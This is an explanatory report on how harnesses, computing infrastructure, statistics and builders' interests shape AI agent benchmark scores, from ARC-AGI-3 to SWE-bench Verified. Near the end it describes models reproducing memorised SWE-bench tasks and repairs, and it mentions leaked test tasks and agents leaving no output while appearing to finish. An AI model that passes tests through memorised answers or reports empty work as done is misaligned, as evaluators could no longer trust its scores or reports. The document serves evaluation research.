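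| Effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With OpenAI's memory features, the effort setting hardly changed Astra's score. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so differences of a point or two could easily be luck. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It was also cheaper to run than in the Standard harness at every setting. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

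With the Standard harness, reasoning effort greatly affected scores, but more effort didn't always raise them. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, Astra may have reasoned privately, lost that reasoning after each move, and not done enough of it to make up for the loss. ARC Prize hasn't tested this explanation.

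At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's designers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could complete the games.

A popular comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW had published the comparison without saying so. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. That is still a large gain for a model released less than two months after Sol, and it can't be due to OpenAI's memory features.

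Harnesses with programming tools can help a model even more. Astra also played in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no tools, not even a notepad.

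Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.2%, also did much better with tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model completed every level in a harness that let it search a log of the game and write scripts. Strands Agents makes that harness, and its test covered 25 games, apparently the public ones, so the comparison with 30.2% is rough. But the difference is too large to come from the choice of games alone.

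### The case for each harness

A shared, minimal harness is the natural choice for comparing models. If every company supplied its own memory system, a model could win because its company is better at summarising old messages. With the Standard harness, all models get the same information and the same chance to take notes. Anyone can also read those notes. In one game, Astra recorded its position as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which shows what information it had at that point. Private reasoning stays on the company's servers, so outsiders can't check what the model carried over from one move to the next. ARC Prize also believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

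But identical rules can affect models unequally. A model that has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when that reasoning is erased than one that has learned to write everything down. The Decoder notes a related complaint, that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. The comparison with humans was also uneven, because the people in ARC Prize's study had no notepad but could remember their thinking from earlier moves.

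The case for testing a model with its company's own features is that customers use them. A business that buys access to Astra can leave the memory settings on, so a test without them underestimates what the business will get. OpenAI therefore recommends that anyone comparing models use the settings it deploys in its own products. But this lets each company decide part of how its own model is tested. Chollet's condition that nobody may develop the features for the benchmark helps, but it is hard to enforce when they run on the company's servers.

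Neither harness can isolate a bare model. ARC Prize acknowledges in its paper that a model might use tools behind its company's interface, where testers can't see them. It also expects the best general ideas from harnesses to be built into models, which would shift the boundary between the two. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a technique people applied to models from outside, and companies later trained models to do it unprompted.

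ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. It considers one a test of how models compare with the same minimal interface, and the other a test of how well a model does with the features its company designed for it. The Provider Adapter also gives companies less reason to publish rival scores from their own harnesses, since an independent tester now runs their preferred settings on games the companies haven't seen.

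This works only if people label the scores. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which can't be a Standard score, alongside the 30.16% that Opus 5 got in July. By late November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. In July, ARC-AGI-3 left more room for improvement than almost any other agent benchmark. By these figures, the leading models now have hardly any room left, although they may still score differently with the Standard harness.

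### How much the harness matters elsewhere

ARC-AGI-3 is unusual because an agent that forgets the rules has no manual to consult. A coding agent that forgets something can usually look at the files again, so the harness could matter less on coding benchmarks. Finding out would require experiments on benchmarks other than ARC-AGI-3.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tried to standardize agent testing. They chose nine models and nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same harness on only two of the benchmarks. On the other seven, anyone comparing models was largely comparing harnesses as well. The team built software that runs any agent on any of the benchmarks and records its cost, then carried out 21,730 runs for about $40,000.

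Harnesses built for one kind of task usually beat a general-purpose one. In comparisons where both ran the same model, the specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so a buyer might still prefer it.

The best harness also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with a harness called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, though their accuracy was within two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues present this ninefold difference in cost as an effect of the harness, but the models and their prices differ too, so the harness can't account for all of it.

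More reasoning didn't reliably help. The team compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and in 21 of them accuracy stayed the same or fell with higher effort. The paper's abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. For the Claude models, "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not hold for the much longer reasoning of recent models. As in the Astra results, the value of extra reasoning depended on what the harness did with it.

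Some harness effects were mistakes. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. One harness instead included instructions to return an answer anyway and mark it as a failure. Some models then gave an explanation instead of a blank, and the grader marked it wrong. A harness supplied with τ-bench had a fault that could raise scores, because its worked examples included test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard them.

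Even the model may differ between tests. The team found that some providers change a model's version without notice while keeping its name, and that resellers may offer versions compressed to different degrees.

The leaderboard has since grown. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 runs from it, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. Testing every model with every harness would cost too much, so many combinations are missing, and researchers can only partly separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's.

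A company's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. On a Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard from the data company Snorkel AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 73.9% with the benchmark's own harness and 65.8% with Google's. Claude Opus 4.7 does slightly better with Anthropic's harness, 68.9% to 66.1%, although a gap that small could be chance. So OpenAI's advice to use the provider's settings may hold for memory features but not for whole harnesses.

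#### Swapping models and harnesses

The direct way to separate model from harness is to run every model with every harness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, did this with four models and four general-purpose harnesses, giving each pair the same tasks, permissions and limits and running every task four times. On 45 tasks from SWE-bench, the average success rates were:

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
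|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

Someone who tested these models only with OpenCode would conclude that MiniMax is nearly twice as good as DeepSeek at repairing software, but DeepSeek scores higher with Codex CLI. Kimi ranks second with OpenCode and last with Codex CLI. DeepSeek's score barely changes between harnesses, so a harness that greatly lowers one model's score can have little effect on another's.

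Codex CLI can also work well with these models. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long inputs, MiniMax scored 87.0% with Codex CLI and between 12.7% and 24.0% with the other three harnesses. Its score with Codex CLI was higher than GPT-5.5's 76.0%, even though GPT-5.5 used a harness from its own maker.

To find out why runs failed, Zhang and colleagues measured the valid completion rate, which is how often an agent finished normally and left something the grader could use, whether or not it was correct. MiniMax with Codex CLI scored only 36.4% on AgentSkillOS, where agents choose from a library of skills and hand over finished files. Just over a third of its runs were valid, but those runs averaged about 95%. The low score came mostly from runs that didn't finish or deliver usable files, although the valid runs may also have been on easier tasks.

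Kimi had the opposite problem on ClawMark, a set of multi-day workflows. With Codex CLI, every run finished properly and the average score was 12.0%. With DeepAgents, only 53% of runs finished properly, but the average score was 58.7%. Kimi also scored about 12% with Pi CLI. In 40.5% of those runs, its reasoning included an intention to act but no action followed. These runs scored hardly any worse than the others, so the missing actions can't be the main cause of the low score.

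If a team has to choose one harness for several models, the study's results support choosing OpenCode. The researchers compared each harness's score with the best that any harness achieved for the same model and benchmark, counting only valid runs. OpenCode averaged 87% of the best score and stayed first when they left out any one model or benchmark, though it was not the best choice for Qwen.

None of the four models in the main comparison was among the strongest of 2026. Researchers disagree about whether stronger models depend less on their harness, and Wang and Huang (2026) review the evidence in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*. In a comparison of ten models, the harness mattered less as models improved at repairing software, but more on open-ended programming work. A study using GAIA found that the most capable model gained the most from a good harness on the harder tasks. Another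 study, based on harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, found that accuracy depended mostly on the model, while the harness changed the cost by a factor of up to 2.6.

Wang and Huang's own experiment used models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. They compared five harnesses on 18 tasks that require an agent to produce files. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files. Of those, 85 ended normally with no sign of a problem, so a grader that relied only on the exit message would have passed them. The share of empty runs ranged from 6% with one harness to 69% with another.

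Even the people who build a harness may not know which part of it produces the score. The best of the five harnesses was the researchers' own, Mingbird, which they had designed around checks that confirm the work exists before the agent may stop. When they switched off these checks, the scores didn't change significantly. Removing a simple rule against repeating the same action hurt the smallest model far more, leaving 8 of its 18 tasks with no files.

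### The computer underneath

The computer that runs the test can change a score too, even if the model and harness stay the same. Anthropic found this out when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, as it describes in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*.

Each task in that benchmark comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system gave each task exactly that amount and immediately stopped any task that exceeded it, while the official leaderboard's system let tasks exceed it temporarily. As many as 6% of Anthropic's tasks failed because of the computing system, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

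The company then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six resource levels, from the strict limit to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit. Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount cut crashes from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were helping agents solve tasks they would otherwise have failed.

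One task involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under a strict memory limit, the computer runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with basic tools and succeed either way. A strict limit therefore favours agents that use little memory, and a generous one favours agents that make good use of heavy software. Anthropic considers both abilities worth testing, but a single score doesn't show which one the benchmark tested.

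The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Giving agents five times as much memory raised their score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it hasn't measured this properly. It saw the same pattern in several of its own models and hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously.

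Anthropic recommends that benchmark makers specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the task stops. Until they do, it advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points. This advice has some credibility because Anthropic's own models often lead by margins that small. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processing power for each task in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

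### Teams of agents

A harness can also divide a job among several agents, which may use the same model or different ones. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a harness covers this arrangement, and a benchmark usually gives the whole team one score. On BrowseComp, a team of Claude Mythos 5 agents beat a single one by about five points. The gain may have come from dividing the searches sensibly, from making several separate attempts and keeping the best answer, or simply from using more tokens.

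A comparison with independent attempts can help tell these apart. If an agent has a 60% chance of completing a task and its failures are unrelated, it has a 93.6% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (its pass@3). A team of three that scores 80% beats the single agent but does worse than three agents that never communicate, provided that someone can recognise the right answer. Real failures are often related, so testers should measure this baseline instead of calculating it. They should also give a single agent the team's whole budget, since simple retries have matched much more elaborate designs.

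One final score can also hide wasted work. Imagine that three agents are repairing a program. The first fixes the fault, the second spends an hour on the same fault, unaware of the first one's work, and the third reads files that nobody needs. The tests pass, so the team gets full marks. If the second agent then saves its own faulty version over the first one's repair, the team gets zero, the same score as a team in which nobody could find the fault. A better model might not help the team that overwrote its own repair, because its agents have no way to tell each other what they have done.

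High token use is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show where the problem is. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of single agents, the 5% of Qwen's software-repair runs with Pi CLI that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of its total, and nearly all the tokens went on failed runs. A team of agents can waste tokens in the same way even in a run that succeeds. To find this waste, testers need a separate log of each agent's token use and messages, so that they can see which work reached the final result and which agents repeated or undid another's work.

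## How far can the rankings be trusted?

Suppose an agent completes 35 of a benchmark's 50 tasks, a score of 70%. Those tasks are a sample of all the similar ones the benchmark's makers could have written, and a different 50 might have suited the agent better or worse. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for this uncertainty:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

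The standard error of a score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. For a score of 70% on 50 tasks, it is 6.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 13 points, so the agent's score on an unlimited number of similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and with 500 tasks the margin is still about 4 points.

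On small benchmarks, even this margin is a little too narrow. In simulated tests of 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a margin of zero to an agent that completes 50 out of 50 tasks, even though it might fail a 51st. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 93% to 100% for that agent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) pointed out that most question-and-answer tests came with no margin at all.

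### Telling two agents apart

Tasks that two agents both pass or both fail don't help to separate them. Suppose agents A and B disagree on 11 of 50 tasks, and A passes eight of these while B passes three. A leads by 10 points, but two equally good agents would split 11 tasks at least this unevenly about 23% of the time. Comparing results task by task still requires far fewer tasks than treating the two scores as unrelated. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, re-analysed 40 comparisons between language models and found that this method typically cut the number of questions needed by more than half.

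The best agents often score too close together for even this method to tell them apart. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, whose entries date from 2023 to 2025 and score at most 79.2%. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only 164 of the 500 tasks could separate them. None of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the top thirty differed significantly. On the full SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, differences were large enough for the same significance test to separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

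More tasks of the same kind would hardly help, because the weaker agent in a pair of leading agents solves almost nothing that the stronger one can't. Liu and colleagues calculate that separating a typical pair would take roughly 26,000 such tasks. About 900 might be enough if one agent did better more consistently on the tasks where their results differ.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found similar ties on other benchmarks. The top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 form a single group with no significant differences, and those on OSWorld-Verified form two groups. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten spanned 19.2 points and formed three groups in September 2024, but two years later the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one group.

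The number of clear winners also depends on how strict the test is. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) examined all 45 pairs of agents in the SWE-bench Verified top ten. Huang judged each pair separately, required a lead of at least 2 points, and found a clear winner in five. But if all ten agents were equally good, 45 tests with a 5% error rate would produce about two false winners on average. After a correction for this, no pair had a clear winner.

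A different grader can change the winner too. Huang notes that on AgentRewardBench, which compares ways of judging web agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first when human experts graded the results, but GPT-4o came first when GPT-4o-mini graded them.

Leaderboards could show groups of tied agents instead of a strict order. They could also give each agent a range of possible ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) explains how to calculate these ranges.

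### Separating the model from its tasks and harness

These comparisons cover complete agents on one set of tasks, but people often want to know which model is better in general, with tasks and harnesses that nobody has tested yet. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies this question, mostly with data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It uses generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, to estimate how much of the variation in results comes from models, tasks, harnesses and combinations of these.

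The combination of model and harness matters most for rankings. *ShellBench* (2026) ran 18 models in each of five harnesses. The harnesses' average scores were within 2.5 points of each other, but the typical model's score varied by 8.3 points between its best and worst harness. Only 1.1 points separated the three leading models' averages. Changing the harness can reverse a ranking, as it did for MiniMax and DeepSeek in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

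For a single benchmark, Hardy and colleagues calculate the reliability of a ranking of models as:

reliability = σ²M ÷ (σ²M + σ²IM/nᵢ + σ²MA/nₐ + σ²e/(nᵢ × nₐ))

Each σ² is a variance, which measures how widely something varies:

- σ²M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and harnesses.
- σ²IM is the variation that arises because some models are better at some tasks than others.
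- σ²MA is the variation that arises because some models do better in some harnesses than others.
- σ²e is everything else, including luck in a single run and quirks of one model with one harness on one task.
- nᵢ is the number of tasks and nₐ is the number of harnesses.

A reliability of 1 means the differences between models' scores would persist with new tasks and harnesses of the same kind, and 0 means none of them would. The formula leaves out how hard the tasks are and how good the harnesses are overall. If every model gets the same ones, these factors shift all the scores together without changing their order.

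Take an invented benchmark with σ²M = 1, σ²IM = 2, σ²MA = 0.8 and σ²e = 3.29. (The 3.29 is the amount of chance variation that the researchers' statistical model assumes for pass/fail results.) With 50 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.04 + 0.4 + 0.033), or 0.68. Other designs give:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.68 |
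| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.71 |

Doubling the number of tasks barely helps because most of the error is the 0.4 from the harnesses, which doesn't depend on the number of tasks. Doubling the number of harnesses takes the same number of runs and halves that error. Even with no extra runs, halving the number of tasks and adding two harnesses raises the reliability to 0.76.

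### Nine benchmarks compared

A buyer choosing a complete agent gets the harness along with the model, so for this purpose Hardy and colleagues count differences due to the harness as part of what the benchmark should measure, not as error. This can change the result a lot. If overall differences between harnesses added a variance of 0.5 to the invented benchmark, and harnesses suiting some tasks better than others added a variance of 1, its reliability for ranking agents would be 0.95.

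The real benchmarks show the same contrast:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Reliability for agents | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench (airline) | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
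| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Measured across the whole field, reliability for agents is between 0.935 and 0.994, which is consistent with the ties at the top of SWE-bench Verified. If a leaderboard includes very weak and very strong agents, most pairs are easy to put in order even when nobody can separate the top ten.

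For the models inside the agents, reliability ranges from 0.148 on Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks, to 0.841 on CORE-Bench Hard, which has only 45, so it doesn't simply rise with the number of tasks. An unlimited number of tasks would raise reliability by about 0.10 on τ-bench's airline tasks and by less on every other benchmark.

Models' scores are less dependable than their rankings. Hardy and colleagues found that for several benchmarks, the reliability of a model's score stays near zero even with more tasks. This matters to anyone who uses a fixed threshold, such as a company that deploys only models scoring above 80%.

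### What more tasks, harnesses and benchmarks buy

Extra tasks reduce the error that comes from models being good at different things, but some tasks contribute much more than others. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. This cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the rankings. Even when the agents being ranked used a harness that hadn't been used to choose the tasks, the best selection method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full benchmark.

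Ndzomga concludes that rankings hold up well when the harness changes. The apparent conflict with Hardy and colleagues' finding arises because the two studies address different questions. Ndzomga compares a short test of complete agents with a long test of the same agents, so a model that benefits from a favourable harness benefits in both tests. Most of the data also come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, so the studies are not independent.

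A benchmark can also get more information from each task by recording how well an agent did, not just whether it passed. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. Contest scores separated the top ten models into three groups. When the researchers instead counted a result as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, and as a fail otherwise, all ten tied. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score split the top ten of the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the older models failed every contest.

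Pass/fail scoring on Terminal-Bench 2.0 discards similar information. Dong and colleagues re-ran a task that involves speeding up a financial calculation, and every run by three leading models passed. Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it 1.3 times as fast. Some tasks, such as making a booking, can only be scored right or wrong. Where finer scoring is possible, it helps mainly when many agents already pass. On MLE-bench, where few did, pass/fail separated the leading models better than the finer score.

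Adding harnesses reduces the error that adding tasks cannot remove. But the formula counts only runs, not the work of making each new harness compatible with the benchmark and every model.

Extra benchmarks help when ranking models on varied work. A model may be unusually good at one benchmark's kind of task, and adding more tasks from that benchmark would only confirm this advantage. Hardy and colleagues therefore add a term to their formula for how much models' relative performance varies between benchmarks, divided by the number of benchmarks. They project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. An airline that wants a customer-service agent would gain less from this, because it doesn't need to know how well the model solves programming puzzles.

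Sampling a few tasks from each of many benchmarks can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144, or 83% less, with a reliability of about 0.71.

A test with only 15 tasks from each benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor way to identify the best one. When the team repeatedly drew that many tasks at random, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks. But models moved by about four places on average, and the top model stayed first in only 83% of the draws.

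### Weaknesses in the evidence

The reliability estimates for models depend on how much a change of harness affects each model, and there is little data on this. Each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, and many models didn't run in all of them. The USACO data cover 13 models and 14 pairs of model and harness, so only one model ran in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of 24 models ran in both. The statistical method can still produce an estimate in such cases, but the estimate then depends heavily on the method's assumptions.

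The intervals are correspondingly wide. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree on the ranking of models, where 1 is perfect agreement. For Online Mind2Web, they estimated 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Many of the paper's charts show 68% intervals, which make the estimates look more precise than the usual 95% intervals would. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to safety tests with four harnesses and four benchmarks, and estimated a reliability of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

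The formula also treats the harnesses as a random sample of those people might use. But most of the benchmarks pair a general-purpose harness with one built for that benchmark. Model rankings may differ more between these two kinds of harness than between two general-purpose ones, which would make the rankings look less reliable than they are for ordinary use. Eleven of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so it is also hard to separate the effect of the harness from that of the benchmark.

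Hardy and colleagues list three harnesses for τ-bench's airline tasks. One of them is faulty, and Kapoor and colleagues had to discard its runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the test tasks this harness leaked are airline tasks, the part of τ-bench that Hardy and colleagues used. If Hardy and colleagues' data include the discarded runs, the airline estimates could be too high or too low.

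Hardy and colleagues estimated each model's ability after adjusting for tasks, harnesses and benchmarks. To check their method against outside evidence, they compared the resulting ranking with the models' rankings on four other benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified, τ²-bench and BFCL, a test of tool use. For the two that overlap with the original nine, they first removed the overlapping benchmark from their data. The average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.789, against 0.463 for a ranking by the plain average of the models' scores. Ignoring ties, this means that about 89% of pairs of models were in the same order, against 73% for the plain average.

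The adjusted estimates agreed better on all four benchmarks, but the 95% intervals for the improvement all included zero. Three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the other involved 20. The combined ranking also relies heavily on one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard. Removing it reduced the ranking's reliability more than removing any other benchmark did, and brought it below the researchers' target.

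Reliability falls when the models are nearly equal, so low reliability doesn't always mean the benchmark is flawed. A highly reliable benchmark may still measure the wrong thing. If agents can copy the answers, for example, it may consistently rank the best copiers first.

Experiments that run every model in every harness avoid the problem of missing combinations. *MedicalHarness* (2026) did this with five models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the combination of the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. In Hardy and colleagues' formula, those shares would give a reliability of about 0.91 with two harnesses and unlimited tasks, slightly above the highest figure for the nine benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ,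 but it suggests that harnesses don't always make a ranking of models as unreliable as they seem to on Online Mind2Web.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found modest effects. It compared three harnesses across seven models and repeated the runs to see how much scores varied by chance. Averaged over the models, no harness was better than another on a set of hard tasks, although each was the best for at least one model. On a larger set, in eight of 12 comparisons of two harnesses with the same model, the scores were within 5 points of each other. A 5-point difference is small compared with the gap between a strong model and a weak one, but several times the gap between the three leading models in *ShellBench*.

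## Who builds agent benchmarks, and how can their interests affect scores?

When the best agents are only a few points apart, small decisions about tasks, settings and reporting can determine which one ranks first. Many of the people making those decisions work for companies that stand to gain or lose from the result.

### What the builders sell

| Kind of builder | Examples | What it sells | How a benchmark could help it |
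|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | OpenAI built SWE-Lancer and MLE-bench | Access to its models | High scores for its own models attract customers |
| Makers of agent products | Cognition built FrontierCode, Sierra built τ-bench | Coding agents, customer-service agents | Tasks from its own line of business advertise its expertise |
| Cloud companies | Amazon Web Services (AWS) built SWE-PolyBench, a set of coding tasks | Computing, and access to models | Good scores for the models and harnesses it offers bring in business |
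| Sellers of training data | Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro, Datacurve built DeepSWE | Data for training models | A test that models fail shows developers what data they need |
| Companies that rank models | Arena runs a public leaderboard | Private evaluations for the developers it ranks | The leaderboard brings in paying developers |
| Universities, non-profits and public institutes | Princeton researchers built SWE-bench, Epoch AI built FrontierMath | Little or nothing, though some do paid work | Striking results attract attention and grants |

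Some builders have several interests at once. Cognition's agent, Devin, can run on other companies' models, so Cognition ranks its own suppliers. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quotes a Cognition executive who praises the model and announces that Devin will use it from launch day. This gives Cognition a motive to favor OpenAI, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition published less than two months after Astra's launch. AWS sells access to both Astra and Amazon's own models, so it can profit whichever does better. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025.

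Arena began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena and is now a business. Under its earlier name, LMArena, it announced a $150 million second funding round led by Felicis and the University of California's investment office. Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round* puts its revenue at an annual rate of $30 million in December 2025, a few months after it began selling evaluations. According to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*, OpenAI, Google and xAI use those evaluations, and all three have models on the leaderboard. Arena has a reason to keep these companies happy, but it also has a reason to be fair, since nobody would pay for its evaluations if the public stopped trusting the leaderboard.

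Non-profits can have commercial ties too. About 96% of the donation money itemised on Epoch AI's *Funders* page came from one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving. But Epoch AI has also worked under contract for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It says that before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes.

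### Choosing the tasks, and when to drop them

A company that writes its own test can choose tasks its product does well. The Astra launch page compares Astra with at least one rival model on four tests that OpenAI labels "internal", and Astra came first on all four. It came behind at least one Claude model on five results from outside benchmarks and indices, including Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierCode. This pattern is only weak evidence of bias, because Astra also led on most of the outside tests, and a company may reasonably test what it has tried to improve. Outsiders can't check the internal tests for bias because they can't run them.

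A company can also influence comparisons by deciding which public benchmark everyone should use. OpenAI has done this twice with SWE-bench.

#### The life of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI worked with the researchers behind SWE-bench to remove its faulty tasks, which had made models look less capable than they were. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified. Companies then used it for about 18 months to compare their models.

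By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark:

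- In 49 tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the repair. For example, one set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the fault report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that the report didn't request. One of these tasks came from a change that had fixed three faults, but the agent gets a description of only one.
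- The other seven had various faults.

OpenAI didn't audit the remaining 362 tasks, so the total could be higher.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, and correctly recalled which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the human repair, and 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what they knew. One model rated how much they revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't disclosed the answer. In one case, GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only the task's ID, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task description and the repair, including the line numbers.

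An agent that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June, so it must have passed about 60 of them. Either many of the faults were smaller obstacles than the reviewers thought, or the model had some idea of what the tests required.

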